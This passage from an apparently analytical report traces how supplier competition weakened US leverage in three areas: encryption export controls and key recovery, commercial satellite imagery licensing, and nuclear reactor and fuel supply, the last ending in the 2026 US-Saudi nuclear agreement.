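From May 1997 the government weakened companies' incentive to accept its offer by letting them sell banks abroad encryption products designed for financial transactions, with keys of any length and no key recovery. In September 1998 it published rules that also gave banks and other financial institutions in 45 countries access to strong general-purpose products. Companies could now sell to banks, which were among the customers that most wanted strong encryption, without promising key recovery.

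The White House's *Administration Updates Encryption Policy* (1998) announced on September 16 that "Requirements for key recovery plans are eliminated" for 56-bit products. Companies could also export encryption of any strength to their own subsidiaries, and to insurers, health organisations and online merchants in the listed countries. The new rule appeared on December 31, the day 56-bit exports were supposed to end.

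Officials still gave easier export treatment to products with key recovery, and in June 1999 William A. Reinsch testified that such incentives were a "fundamental feature" of the policy (Reinsch 1999). These incentives lost most of their value in January 2000, when the government let companies export retail encryption products of any key length.

### Persuading other suppliers

If every country that made encryption products had required key recovery, customers who disliked it would have had only free software as an alternative. In November 1996 Clinton appointed David Aaron, his ambassador to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), as special envoy for cryptography. Most of the OECD's 29 members were rich countries, and several made encryption products.

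The OECD's 1997 guidelines gave Aaron little support for key recovery. They stated that national policies "may allow lawful access to plaintext, or cryptographic keys", but also that markets should drive the development of encryption, and they were not binding. Jarvis and Martin report that France supported key escrow, while Australia, Canada, Denmark and Finland opposed it. In September 1997 Robert Litt of the Justice Department told Congress that a consensus for key recovery was emerging in much of the world (*Testimony of Robert S. Litt*). A month later the European Commission opposed key recovery, warning that people who feared monitoring might stay offline.

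Aaron did better with the Wassenaar Arrangement, the looser group of 33 countries that had replaced CoCom. Its rules had let members allow unrestricted export of mass-market encryption software of any key length. In December 1998 the members agreed to limit this exemption to keys of 64 bits or less, and to stop controlling any product with a key of 56 bits or less. Diffie and Landau call the deal a coup for the Clinton administration, since it could have slowed foreign competitors. But each government still decided for itself what to license, and no member had to require key recovery. The agreement also came nearly three months after the United States had dropped its own key-recovery condition for 56-bit products, so even perfect enforcement could not have restored the original bargain.

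### Why the bargain failed

Jarvis and Martin conclude that companies' warnings about lost foreign sales were most likely the decisive cause of the government's retreat. They base this mainly on interviews in 2021 with eleven people, including former officials, campaigners and industry figures. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired Clinton's inter-agency committee on encryption until 1997, told them that industry was "the strongest voice and the biggest factor". He recalled that by late 1997 officials generally felt it was too late to hold American companies back. If he is right, EFF's machine of July 1998 can't have changed their minds, though it may have affected the timing and terms of the retreat.

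The effect of lobbying is hard to separate from the effect of substitute products, because the lobbyists' main argument was that customers would buy elsewhere. Free software seems to have had little direct effect. McConnell called PGP "background noise", and most of the interviewees who discussed it agreed that it had not worried officials. The argument about losing customers worked better, but Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the NSA, said that nobody had looked at it very closely. He thought foreign customers might have accepted key recovery if their own country held the keys and its courts controlled access. Baker had left the NSA in 1994, so he was not describing the 1996 negotiations as an insider. The interviews are better evidence of what officials believed about foreign competition than of how many sales it took.

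Richard George, a technical director at the NSA, disagreed with the others. He blamed court rulings and public anger over privacy, and did not think industry had much influence. McConnell, who was closer to the decision, said the briefs to senior officials never mentioned the court cases. Baker thought privacy campaigners would probably have lost alone but were formidable alongside Silicon Valley. His view fits the rest of the testimony better than George's.

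Expense and practical drawbacks also counted against key recovery, although nobody measured by how much. A group of cryptographers warned in May 1997 that it would make systems less secure and much more expensive. Denning notes that businesses wanted spare keys for stored files, which they could otherwise lose, but had less use for them in phone calls and other passing messages. Intelligence agencies intercepted these passing messages. Reinsch's 1996 memo describes police radios whose escrow features could silence them for up to ten seconds, and American police forces did not buy them.

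Distrust of American intelligence could have had the same effect on foreign sales as high costs or a general dislike of spare keys. Diffie and Landau stress European anger over Echelon, an American-led network for intercepting communications. But the European Parliament report they cite dates from April 1999, so it helps explain why Europe later loosened its controls but not why the United States retreated in 1998. Sales records might have separated these causes. In 1997 and 1998 a company could offer the same foreign customer a 56-bit product without key recovery or a 128-bit product with it. Customers' choices would have shown how much strength they would give up to avoid a spare key. Comparing sales of products whose keys were held in the United States with sales of those whose keys were held in the customer's own country would have shown how much of the objection was to Washington. Neither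 Reinsch's testimony nor the interviews include such figures.

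## How rival sellers ended the superpower monopoly on satellite imagery

In the 1960s only the United States and the Soviet Union could photograph the Earth in detail from orbit, and both kept the pictures secret. By 2020 more than 40 countries besides the United States had imaging satellites, according to NOAA's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020). NOAA, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, licenses American companies' satellites for the Commerce Department.

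Governments lost control of encryption software because anyone could copy it. People can copy a satellite image too, but last month's image does not show which ships are in port today. Anyone who wants current images needs a supplier with a satellite, so the monopoly lasted until other countries launched their own satellites. Satellite operators are also few and easy to identify, which made them easier for the US government to regulate than volunteer programmers.

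### What an image shows

Ground sample distance is the width of ground that one image pixel covers, so a smaller figure means more detail. A 30-metre pixel blends an area larger than three tennis courts into a single shade. Going from 10 metres to 1 metre puts 100 times as many pixels on the same area.

In *Sentinels Rising* (1998), Grundhauser collected estimates of how much detail military analysts need. The table combines these estimates with descriptions of one-metre images from *Commercial Satellite Imagery Comes of Age* (Issues in Science and Technology) and of 0.3-metre images from *5 misconceptions about commercial satellite imagery* (L3Harris, 2023).

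| Ground sample distance | Length of a 15-metre aircraft | What an analyst can recognise |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | Half a pixel | Cities, harbours and airfields |
| 10 m | 1.5 pixels | Ships and aircraft, with their number and general class; vehicles only as unidentified objects |
| 1 m | 15 pixels | Particular types of aircraft; trucks as distinct from tanks |
| 0.3 m | 50 pixels | Types and colours of vehicles; crowds, but rarely a single person |

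These thresholds are rough. By older estimates, an analyst needed 4.5-metre images to detect an aircraft at all, but in a Carnegie Endowment study of the late 1980s, analysts found and classified aircraft in 10-metre images. Grundhauser, a US Air Force officer, calculated that one-metre images would be good enough for nearly 60 per cent of the intelligence tasks on his list and 85 per cent of the targeting tasks.

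### From spy film to open sales

The American Corona satellites took more than 800,000 pictures in just over a decade from August 1960, with resolutions between 2 and 11 metres. Grundhauser credits them with proving that the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than many Americans feared. Soviet satellites photographed American forces in the same way. Neither government sold its pictures, so a country had little reason to worry that a hostile neighbour would buy pictures of its territory.

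NASA launched the first civilian satellite for observing land, Landsat 1, in 1972. Its resolution was 80 metres, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Remote Sensing by Satellite*, and Landsat 4 improved this to 30 metres in 1982. The government then tried to turn the programme into a business, but prices rose steeply and demand fell.

France launched SPOT 1 in 1986. It took black-and-white images with a resolution of 10 metres and could photograph the same place again sooner than Landsat could. By 1989 French images were outselling American ones. The Soviet Union also began selling satellite photographs in the late 1980s. By 1997, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Russia was selling images from a military satellite with a resolution of one metre, which it reduced to two metres before sale. In 1999 a Russian-American venture was offering 1.5-metre images.

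The US armed forces also bought foreign images. They used SPOT images to plan air raids on Baghdad in the 1991 Gulf War, and Pentagon officials later described the US Air Force as SPOT's biggest customer.

### Why Washington licensed its own companies

In 1992 Congress passed the Land Remote Sensing Policy Act, which replaced an earlier, more restrictive law on private satellites. President Clinton issued a directive in March 1994 on how officials should judge licence applications. The directive set no limit on resolution (Vedda, 2017, *Updating National Policy on Commercial Remote Sensing*). Officials would decide case by case and favour satellites whose performance foreign satellites already matched or soon would.

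In practice they let American companies go further than that. Lockheed got a licence in April 1994 for a satellite called Ikonos. The first one failed at launch, but a second reached orbit in September 1999 and took black-and-white images with pixels 0.82 metres across on the ground. No foreign company was selling images as detailed.

The US government had concluded that detailed images would reach the market whatever it did. The White House's *Foreign Access to Remote Sensing Space Capabilities* (1994) observed that more nations were developing satellites, and officials worried that France, Russia and India might dominate sales. If a French or Russian company sold the best images, Washington would have no say over who bought pictures of American forces, whereas it could attach conditions to the licence an American company would need. Officials were also motivated by concern for the health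 of the aerospace industry after the Cold War.

The government was doing the opposite with encryption, holding American companies back while foreign competitors such as Brokat took some of their customers.

The American government was also much stricter with radar satellites, which can take images at night and through cloud. In 2002 American companies could not sell radar images finer than 5 metres, although Canada was planning a satellite that would produce finer ones. Germany and Italy began launching one-metre radar satellites in 2006 and 2007. Ten years later Vedda found no American companies competing to sell radar images, and he blamed regulation. By 2020 the American limit had fallen to 0.5 metres, but some foreign companies were selling 0.24-metre images.

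American companies thus led in optical images, where the government had let them move first, but fell behind in radar, where it had not. This supports the 1994 policy but does not prove that it worked, because radar satellites also cost more and took longer to develop, and foreign governments owned or heavily subsidised many of the competing systems.

### Shutter control and the Afghanistan contract

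The main condition in the new licences was shutter control, the government's power to order operators to stop collecting or selling images of an area. The Commerce Department could use this power whenever the defence secretary saw a threat to national security, or the secretary of state saw a threat to foreign policy or international obligations.

News organisations objected that this was prior restraint, the same argument Bernstein was making about encryption. The power also had a commercial cost even if the government never used it, because customers who might lose access in a crisis had reason to buy from a foreign company instead. Each customer who did so reduced the share of imagery sales that the government could block.

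When the United States began bombing Afghanistan in October 2001, it avoided a court fight by buying exclusive rights to all images of the war zone taken by Space Imaging's Ikonos satellite. The buyer was the National Imagery and Mapping Agency, which supplied the armed forces with maps and satellite images. The agency extended the 30-day contract for another 30 days in November, and it decided which images the public could see. According to KeepTrack, a satellite-tracking website, the initial price was more than $1.9 million, and a Space Imaging executive called the deal "a wonderful business transaction".

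Critics accused the government of hiding the war from the public. But the contract was a cheap and legally safe way to deny images to an enemy, because Ikonos was then the only source of one-metre images on the market. Another American company launched QuickBird the same month, a third followed in 2003, and foreign satellites came after them. With several sellers, the government would have to buy out every one, and the last to agree could charge the most, since it would otherwise have the market to itself. Vedda concluded in 2017 that the method was no longer viable, and noted that the government had still never used shutter control.

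### The Kyl-Bingaman Amendment

One restriction, the Kyl-Bingaman Amendment, applied all the time. Part of the defence authorisation act for 1997, it lets the government license images of Israel only if they are no more detailed than those already available from commercial sources, which officials have taken to mean foreign sources. As foreign companies sell sharper images of Israel, American companies can therefore be licensed to do so as well.

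In 1998 regulators set the limit at 2 metres and kept it there until July 2020. The table shows how long before that date some foreign sources were already providing sharper imagery than the limit allowed.

| Foreign source | Date | Ground sample distance | Time until July 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian photographs, sold through a joint venture with American companies | On sale by autumn 1999 | 1.5 m | About 21 years |
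| EROS A, a US-Israeli venture | Launched December 2000 | 1.8 m | 19½ years |
| EROS B, Israel | Launched April 2006 | 0.7 m | 14 years |
| Kompsat-2, South Korea | Launched July 2006 | 1 m | 14 years |
| Pléiades 1A, France | Launched December 2011 | 0.7 m | 8½ years |

Counting from the earliest dates makes the rule look worse than it was. The Russian satellites used film that had to come back to Earth, so they could not supply images continuously, and Israel had its own reasons not to allow sales of detailed pictures of Israel from an Israeli satellite. The case against the rule is stronger from 2006, when Israel, Russia and South Korea each launched a satellite with a resolution of one metre or better within about three months. Counting from then, the limit lagged the technology by 14 years. It probably lagged actual sales of images of Israel by less, because a satellite's owner may choose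 not to sell them.

Part of the delay came from regulators not beginning a formal review until 2017, according to *The US Law Restricting Satellite Imagery of Palestine-Israel*, published by Al-Shabaka, a Palestinian policy network that opposed the restriction. The rest came from their test, which was whether finer images were "readily and consistently" available. In October 2018 the Department of Commerce found that they were not. According to Al-Shabaka, foreign companies were by then offering images at resolutions of 0.4 to 0.7 metres, and researchers outside the United States were buying them. Al-Shabaka suspected that American officials had failed to buy such images because of the amendment itself. But the amendment did not bind American resellers of foreign images, so this explanation works only if some sellers misunderstood it.

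The next review loosened the limit. Brothers (2020), in *Kyl-Bingaman Update*, told an advisory committee that 12 commercial operators in eight foreign countries had satellites that could take sharper images than the 2-metre limit allowed. Her office contacted 16 operators and resellers. Five sold images of Israel finer than 2 metres, seven did not, and four gave no clear answer. The office obtained 12 samples and had the resolution of each checked twice. The sharpest was 0.4 metres, which became the new limit. American companies could now provide images with 25 times as many pixels for the same area of ground.

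Fewer than a third of the sellers had said yes, but one willing seller is enough for a buyer. Several of the relevant satellites were already in orbit at the time of the 2018 finding, so the change probably came more from a better search than from new competition. A control of this kind loosens only when someone assesses the substitutes, and regulators can keep it in place for years by demanding strong proof.

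An Israeli defence official warned that armed groups could use the sharper images to locate military and civilian sites, according to Israel Hayom's *High-res satellite images could help Hezbollah, Hamas target Israel* (2020). These groups could already have bought such images from foreign companies, though perhaps with more trouble. The amendment still applies. An executive at the American radar company Umbra told the trade publication Payload that in August 2023 NOAA lifted its resolution limits everywhere except over Israel. When Hamas attacked Israel that October, American companies with 0.3-metre satellites still could not release their best images.

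### The 2020 licensing rule

In May 2020 NOAA applied a similar idea to the whole industry, this time to loosen restrictions on American companies. A draft rule the year before had sorted satellites by the risk they posed to national security, but companies complained that nearly all satellites would count as high-risk. The final rule instead sorts them by whether someone else already supplies the same data.

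| Who already supplies substantially the same data? | Tier | Subject to shutter control? | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone outside US licensing, such as a foreign company | 1 | No | The legal minimum |
| Only other US licensees | 2 | Yes | Needs the owner's consent to take detailed images of another satellite |
| Nobody | 3 | Yes | As for tier 2, plus possible temporary conditions, normally for one to three years |

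Two sets of data are "substantially the same" if buyers would treat one as a market substitute for the other. The rule in eCFR's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020) lists factors such as how often a satellite can photograph a place and what restrictions foreign governments impose on competing images. A satellite that returns every hour could therefore count as new even if its pictures were no sharper than anyone else's. When a foreign competitor catches up, the Commerce Department can move the American satellite to a less restrictive tier.

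NOAA gave two reasons for the change. First, restricting an American company does not prevent the harm if a foreign one sells the same images, and the armed forces have to adapt anyway. Second, a regulator that loosens a limit only after foreign companies have passed it guarantees that American companies will be "no better than tied for first place". NOAA added that its own rules had arguably driven some operators to set up abroad. There were about 29 foreign systems in 2006, and foreign operators had since launched or planned more than 250.

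The defence and state departments can still object to a satellite's tier and appeal, but the new rules give the government a limited time to protect its operations from a new capability. Under the older rules, restrictions on a company had no end date and lasted until competition made them pointless.

### What the first suppliers kept

The United States still had better satellites of its own. In August 2019 President Trump released a photograph of an Iranian rocket launch site, taken by a reconnaissance satellite launched in 2011. The Space Review's *Intersections in real time* calls the photograph "remarkably detailed". But such satellites are few, and by 2002 intelligence agencies were already buying commercial images for work that didn't need the highest resolution.

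Governments with many satellites could also get images sooner. In October 1997 a US Air Force team posed as an enemy and tried to track an aircraft deployment to Bahrain, using only public information and commercial images. The team learned the destination and the mission from the internet, but had trouble getting pictures. Canada's radar satellite was busy over Antarctica, and India could not deliver images in time. SPOT supplied a few images, which showed the headquarters, a tent city, aircraft shelters and refuelling areas. At the time, an ordinary SPOT order took two to three weeks.

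This advantage has shrunk a great deal. Werner (2026), in *Earth observation operators push to deliver satellite images within minutes*, describes a January 2026 demonstration in which the American company Vantor had an image at 0.3-metre resolution ready for customers 13 minutes after announcing that it would take one. The satellite was already passing overhead, so the 13 minutes do not include the wait for a pass. More satellites shorten that wait, and several companies have launched them.

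Skilled analysis was harder to buy than images. Journalists with commercial images miscounted the burning reactors at Chernobyl in 1986 and put India's 1998 nuclear test sites in the wrong place. Interpreting images relies on tacit knowledge that takes years of practice to acquire. Even the United States had trouble getting useful intelligence from its satellites to air and ground units during the Gulf War. Software now does some of this work. Space42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, says its AI system turns radar images into usable intelligence within minutes.

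### The Gulf in 2026

The 2026 war with Iran showed how much control Washington still had. In April, American companies began withholding images of the Gulf at the government's request (Kelevitch, *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence*, 2026). One of them, Planet Labs, restored its supply in July, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026). By November the administration was putting new pressure on companies to withhold detailed images of conflict zones, according to a *New York Times* report summarised in Abdel-Ghani's *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026).

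A request is weaker than a shutter-control order, and the 2020 rule exempts tier 1 satellites even from orders. Companies still have reason to agree to requests because, as Vedda had noted, an operator's home government grants its licence and is probably one of its best customers.

Officials and members of Congress feared that Iran was using commercial images to target American bases, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026). The Columbia Journalism Review found no evidence that Iran had used images from any American company. Iran could also get images from Russia, according to SatNews' *Russian Satellite Imagery Assists Iranian Targeting of U.S. Military Facilities* (2026). Chinese companies were another possible source for America's opponents. In April 2025 the State Department accused Chang Guang Satellite Technology, which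 sells images from its own large fleet of satellites, of supporting attacks by the Houthis in Yemen. The company denied it.

The restrictions most affected people who were not fighting. In May the *Washington Post* identified damage to at least 228 structures and pieces of equipment at 15 American military sites. Its reporters started from 128 satellite images that Iranian media had published, and checked 109 of them against images from Sentinel-2, a European satellite programme whose data is free. Sentinel-2's best resolution is 10 metres, about the same as SPOT's in 1986. The reporters could use its images to check whether a large building had changed, but not to replace the detailed images they could no longer buy.

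Washington also had some influence over its allies' companies. Kelevitch reports that European export controls delayed images of the Gulf of Oman after an American diplomatic request. The risk of losing access gave states in the region a reason to own satellites, especially after the United States temporarily withdrew imagery from Ukraine in 2025. The United Arab Emirates had gone furthest. Its five radar satellites, which Washington cannot switch off, have a resolution of 0.25 metres and were in full operation by June 2026.

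The Emirates built their satellites with Iceye, a Finnish company, and still depend on foreign design. Saudi Arabia signed a defence agreement in August with Turkey and Pakistan, which both have imaging satellites. But Turkey decides where its satellites are pointed, and Pakistan relies on China to launch its own. Kelevitch understates the change in concluding that the Gulf states have merely swapped one dependence for another, because a state with several suppliers is harder to cut off than a state with one. But unlike someone with a copy of PGP, these states still need other governments' cooperation to replace or improve what they have.

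## Reactor and fuel supply as a nonproliferation inducement

A country that bought an American power reactor in the 1960s needed enriched uranium to run it, and outside the communist world the US government was the main seller. In return for reactors and fuel, buyers promised to use them peacefully and to let inspectors check. The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty widened the bargain by offering help with nuclear power to countries that gave up nuclear weapons altogether.

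Mined uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form that splits easily. Enrichment raises this share to between 3 and 5 per cent for most power reactors, and to about 90 per cent for weapons. A running reactor also turns some of its uranium into plutonium, the other material for bombs, and a chemical process called reprocessing can extract it from the used fuel. A country with its own enrichment plant can fuel its reactors without a foreign supplier and also make the part of a bomb that is hardest to get. The United States was therefore willing to sell reactors but tried to stop enrichment and reprocessing from spreading.

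### From Atoms for Peace to Article IV

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that the nuclear powers contribute uranium to a bank, from which an international agency would supply other countries for peaceful use. Nobody set up the bank, as Issues in Science and Technology's *The Nuclear Power Bargain* notes, but the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957. *Updating the 'Atoms for Peace' bargain for the new nuclear age* (Nephew and Bowen, 2025) points out that the agency's founding statute emphasized spreading nuclear technology much more than controlling it.

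Most of the help went through agreements between two governments. Section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires such an agreement, known as a "123 agreement", before American companies can export reactors or fuel. Knowledge spread more freely. At a conference in Geneva in August 1955, scientists from some seventy countries, including the Soviet Union, presented about a thousand papers, many of them on previously secret reactor physics and design. The American delegation brought a small working reactor.

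The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, turned the exchange into law. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted IAEA safeguards, the inspections and accounting that check where nuclear material goes. Under Article IV, members have an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and are supposed to help each other develop it. The treaty now has 191 members.

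Article IV made later bargaining harder for the suppliers. A country that had joined the treaty and kept its promises could claim help that it was already owed. A supplier that then asked for more, such as a promise not to enrich uranium, appeared to be demanding a second concession for the same help, because the treaty does not forbid enrichment or reprocessing. Nephew and Bowen call this omission a well-known loophole, and describe a widespread feeling among states without nuclear weapons that a cartel controls their access to a lucrative technology.

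### Knowledge given once and fuel sold every year

The United States could not take back the Geneva papers or the training it had given foreign engineers, though both may have won it goodwill and customers. Selling designs also risked creating competitors. *U.S. Nuclear Non-Proliferation Policy* (1980), a report by the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, found that American technology sales had helped some foreign companies become rival reactor makers.

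Reactor fuel, like the oil promised to North Korea, had to be supplied repeatedly. Light-water reactors, the type American companies sold, need about a third of their fuel replaced every 12 to 18 months. A customer could protect itself for a while by stockpiling fuel, or it could choose a reactor that did not need enriched uranium. Canada sold one that ran on natural uranium and used heavy water, a rare form of water, to keep the reaction going. India chose this design for most of its power reactors.

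### How the United States lost its enrichment monopoly

According to *Uranium Enrichment Services Pricing*, there was no market in enrichment in 1967 because the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) supplied the whole non-communist world. Customers delivered uranium and paid the AEC to enrich it. GAO also says the United States had a monopoly on enrichment for reactors outside the communist world into the early 1970s. American companies won 86 per cent of the non-communist world's reactor exports between 1970 and 1973.

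Western Europe expected to keep depending on American fuel. In 1973 or 1974, a subcommittee of the U.S. Congress considered raising the limit on government transfers of uranium-235 to the European Atomic Energy Community from 215,000 kilograms to whatever the community needed to run reactors with a total capacity of 35,000 megawatts.

The AEC had begun to require customers to sign long-term contracts years before delivery, and utilities hurried to order. By mid-1974 the AEC had committed all the enrichment capacity of its three plants, and it stopped signing firm contracts. Some applicants got conditional contracts, which did not guarantee them fuel. When GAO reviewed how the AEC had allocated the contracts, it included maintaining American leverage among the policy issues.

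President Ford proposed new enrichment capacity in June 1975. The Energy Research and Development Administration, which had taken over the existing enrichment plants, said he wanted to assure customers at home and abroad of supply and to keep the country's lead as a supplier. But he wanted private companies to build the new plants, and Congress did not pass his bill.

Customers could buy enrichment elsewhere. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany had agreed in 1970 to enrich uranium together through a company called Urenco. France founded Eurodif with several partners in 1973, and its plant opened in 1979. The Soviet Union had begun selling enrichment to Western utilities in the early 1970s. All three suppliers existed before the United States decided to stop taking orders, but that decision gave them customers and a good argument for building more capacity.

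GAO's *Uranium Enrichment Policies and Operations* (1977) found that American plants still served most foreign reactors, under contracts signed earlier. For the future, one of its planning cases assumed that the United States would have only 35 per cent of the foreign market. Ten years earlier, the figure would have been 100. Testimony in GAO's *The U.S. Uranium Enrichment Services Program* (1985) describes a steady decline since then and attributes it to foreign competition, high American prices, weaker growth in nuclear power, a resale market in enriched uranium, and a law that made the programme recover its full costs from customers.

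### Tarapur

The United States tested its leverage as a fuel supplier at Tarapur, a nuclear plant north of Bombay. General Electric had built the plant's two small reactors, which started up in 1969. Under a thirty-year agreement made in 1963, the United States agreed to sell India all the enriched uranium the plant needed, and India agreed to use no other fuel there and to accept inspections of the plant. India did not join the NPT.

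In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied and that used American heavy water. India had promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, and it called the explosion peaceful. International inspectors had no access to CIRUS, and India could run it without further foreign help. Canada stopped its nuclear assistance, including work on a power reactor in Rajasthan that India later finished by itself.

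Congress responded with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. The act required countries without recognised nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear plants, not only those using American supplies, before they could get American reactors or fuel. After a grace period, this condition also applied to agreements the United States had already signed. India refused and argued that Washington was breaking the 1963 contract. In 1980 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission opposed two more fuel shipments to Tarapur. President Carter overruled it and the House voted to block the shipments, but the Senate allowed them by two votes.

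In 1982 President Reagan and Prime Minister Indira Gandhi settled the dispute by agreeing that France would supply the fuel. India kept the inspections at Tarapur but accepted none at its other sensitive plants. By the time the agreement expired in 1993, France had adopted the American condition and refused to continue supplying fuel. China sold India fuel in 1995, and Russia did so in 2001 and 2006, despite objections from other suppliers.

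India had little reason to accept full safeguards. They would have closed off its weapons option, and the fuel served only two small reactors. The United States was asking for far more than Tarapur's electricity was worth to India, and would probably have failed even without France. The French offer did let Washington avoid a cutoff that might have led India to end the inspections at Tarapur as well.

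### Whether stricter conditions cost the United States its leverage

The dates only weakly support American reactor exporters' claim that the 1978 Act lost them sales. According to GAO, the American share of reactor exports outside the communist world fell from 86 per cent in 1970–1973 to less than half in 1974–1979. Most of the second period had passed before the Act took effect. GAO could not determine what effect the Act had on exports, and its 1985 list of reasons for the decline in enrichment omits nonproliferation conditions. The AEC's full order book and the rise of European manufacturers explain more than the Act does.

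Conditions mattered when other suppliers did not share them, because a customer could avoid them by switching suppliers. The suppliers understood this, and after the Indian test, the United States, the Soviet Union and five other countries began meeting in London in 1975 to agree on common rules. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published its first guidelines in 1978. In 1992 its members agreed to demand safeguards on all of a customer's nuclear plants, as the United States, Canada and some other suppliers already did.

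The group coordinated controls on nuclear exports, roughly as CoCom did for exports to communist states, but it included the Soviet Union, the West's chief rival. Moscow had its own reasons to fear the spread of nuclear weapons, including to its allies. Each government still made its own licensing decisions, however, as the Russian sales to Tarapur showed.

Shared rules gave suppliers some power over India again. Its natural-uranium reactors were short of fuel in the 2000s, and few countries would sell it any. In 2008, at American request, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rule requiring safeguards on all nuclear facilities. India put its civilian reactors under safeguards but kept its military ones closed to inspectors, which was much less than Congress had demanded thirty years earlier. On this evidence, the stricter conditions preserved some leverage when suppliers applied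 them together, but the United States gained little from them while major competitors did not apply them.

### Studies of nuclear assistance

Researchers disagree about whether the bargain made nuclear weapons less likely to spread. In *Supply to Deny*, Gibbons argues that it did, using case studies of how governments decided whether to join nonproliferation agreements. After the Indian test, most major suppliers made their help conditional on joining, and she finds that the prospect of nuclear technology helped persuade countries to do so. Indonesia, Japan and Egypt, for example, joined the NPT partly to get technology from Western suppliers.

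In a statistical study, *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) found that "sensitive" transfers, meaning help that bears directly on making weapons material or bombs, were an important determinant of which countries got nuclear weapons. This is weak evidence against the bargain because selling a country a power reactor differs from selling it an enrichment plant. Sensitive transfers were also rare. Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, counts at least fourteen between 1958 and 2002 and says they had limited success.

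Matthew Fuhrmann's work is a more direct challenge because it covers ordinary civilian help. His *Spreading Temptation* (2009) analysed more than 2,000 bilateral nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 and found that countries receiving such help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they also faced security threats. Civilian programmes train people in skills that a weapons programme can use. *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, found a similar pattern in the IAEA's technical assistance. Since 1972, states that received help related to the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes making and processing fuel, had been more likely to pursue weapons.

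Both findings may have the causation backwards, because a government already thinking about a bomb has an extra reason to ask for civilian nuclear help. Statistical controls for threats and wealth remove only part of this problem. Few countries have ever tried to build nuclear weapons, so a handful of cases can also change the estimates substantially.

Gibbons, Fuhrmann, Brown and Kaplow may all be right, because they studied different questions. Gibbons asked whether offers of technology persuaded countries to make nonproliferation commitments, while the other three used statistics to examine what countries did after receiving it. A country can join the NPT to get nuclear assistance, and what it learns can later make a weapon easier to build. The treaty would still discourage it from building one, by exposing it to inspections and making a weapons programme illegal.

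The agreements Fuhrmann studied also raise doubts about how often suppliers used their leverage for nonproliferation. He found that governments mostly gave nuclear help to strengthen allies, to court the enemies of their enemies and, if they were democracies, to support other democracies. Nonproliferation explained little of this help. Suppliers often got something in return for their technology, as Wagner's objection to Hirschman would predict, but not restraint about weapons.

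Even when countries did show restraint, nuclear supply was not necessarily the decisive pressure. *Nonproliferation, nuclear security, and the U.S. role in nuclear energy markets* (Bunn, 2017) says the United States repeatedly used its lead in the nuclear market to bring countries into the NPT and to discourage enrichment. But it also imposed sanctions and threatened to abandon allies, and Bunn thinks the market was often not the most important factor. Cleary, in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making*, concludes that Washington had to make a country believe their whole relationship was at stake, and often would not take that risk. Sokolski, in *Moving Beyond Pretense*, which includes Cleary's chapter, treats the record with Iran, Brazil, South Korea and Pakistan as a warning against assuming that suppliers can easily persuade customers not to make fuel.

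Eliza Gheorghe argues in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019) that, without a cartel, more suppliers mean more competition for customers, and buyers can play them off against each other. Great powers can restrain the trade, but she argues that they do this best when one of them dominates and worst when several compete, particularly if they are hostile to each other. Her theory fits the change between the 1960s and the 1970s well, but it fits the Nuclear Suppliers Group less well because the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated there in the middle of the Cold War.

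### The reactor market in 2026

Russia and China account for the vast majority of planned new reactors, according to Helmeci and Goldman (2025) in *Reframing the U.S. Role in a New Nuclear Renaissance*. Many of these are for their own use, and China has so far completed power reactors abroad only in Pakistan, so Russia is the stronger exporter. Helmeci and Goldman think fuel offers the greatest leverage. Price and Ahn (2025) warn in *Fully Fueled*, a memo for the advocacy group Third Way, that Russia and China dominate enrichment and use attractive fuel contracts to win reactor customers. The United States has thus lost to them part of the position that the AEC held in 1967.

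Nephew and Bowen explain why American reactors are hard to sell. The only two that US companies have licensed and finished at home since the 1970s, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, took more than twice as long and cost more than twice as much as planned. The owners of another pair in South Carolina stopped building them after spending $9 billion. A foreign buyer has to deal with several American agencies for export permits and others for loans, whereas Russian and Chinese state companies can negotiate the reactor and the financing together. Their loans are also usually more generous. The United States finds it hard to ask for more nonproliferation promises than its competitors do when it offers worse terms.

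Egypt joined the NPT partly for Western technology but now buys Russian reactors. It has not accepted the Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors more information and wider access, including to undeclared sites. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) suggested that Washington "buy out" allies' plans for enrichment or reprocessing with political, economic and military help, because rivals offered fuel services without the American conditions. Such an inducement would no longer depend on nuclear supply.

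In 2009 the United Arab Emirates accepted the strictest American terms, which officials called the "gold standard". It adopted the Additional Protocol and gave up both enrichment and reprocessing. It then bought its reactors from South Korea, which used technology of American origin. Rival suppliers did not prevent the agreement, partly because the Emirates wanted to prove that a country could have modern nuclear power without making fuel. The Emirates also lost little by agreeing. Only Taiwan has since accepted similar terms, and Nephew and Bowen suspect that it did so largely because it needed American support against China.

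### The agreement with Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia wanted to make its own fuel and could choose among suppliers. By July 2024 its approved bidders reportedly included Chinese, French, South Korean and Russian companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation*. In July 2026, after more than a decade of on-and-off talks, Saudi Arabia signed a thirty-year agreement with the United States on terms far looser than those the United Arab Emirates had accepted.

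| | United Arab Emirates, 2009 | Saudi Arabia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol | Required | Not required; extra inspections only at sites of US-Saudi cooperation |
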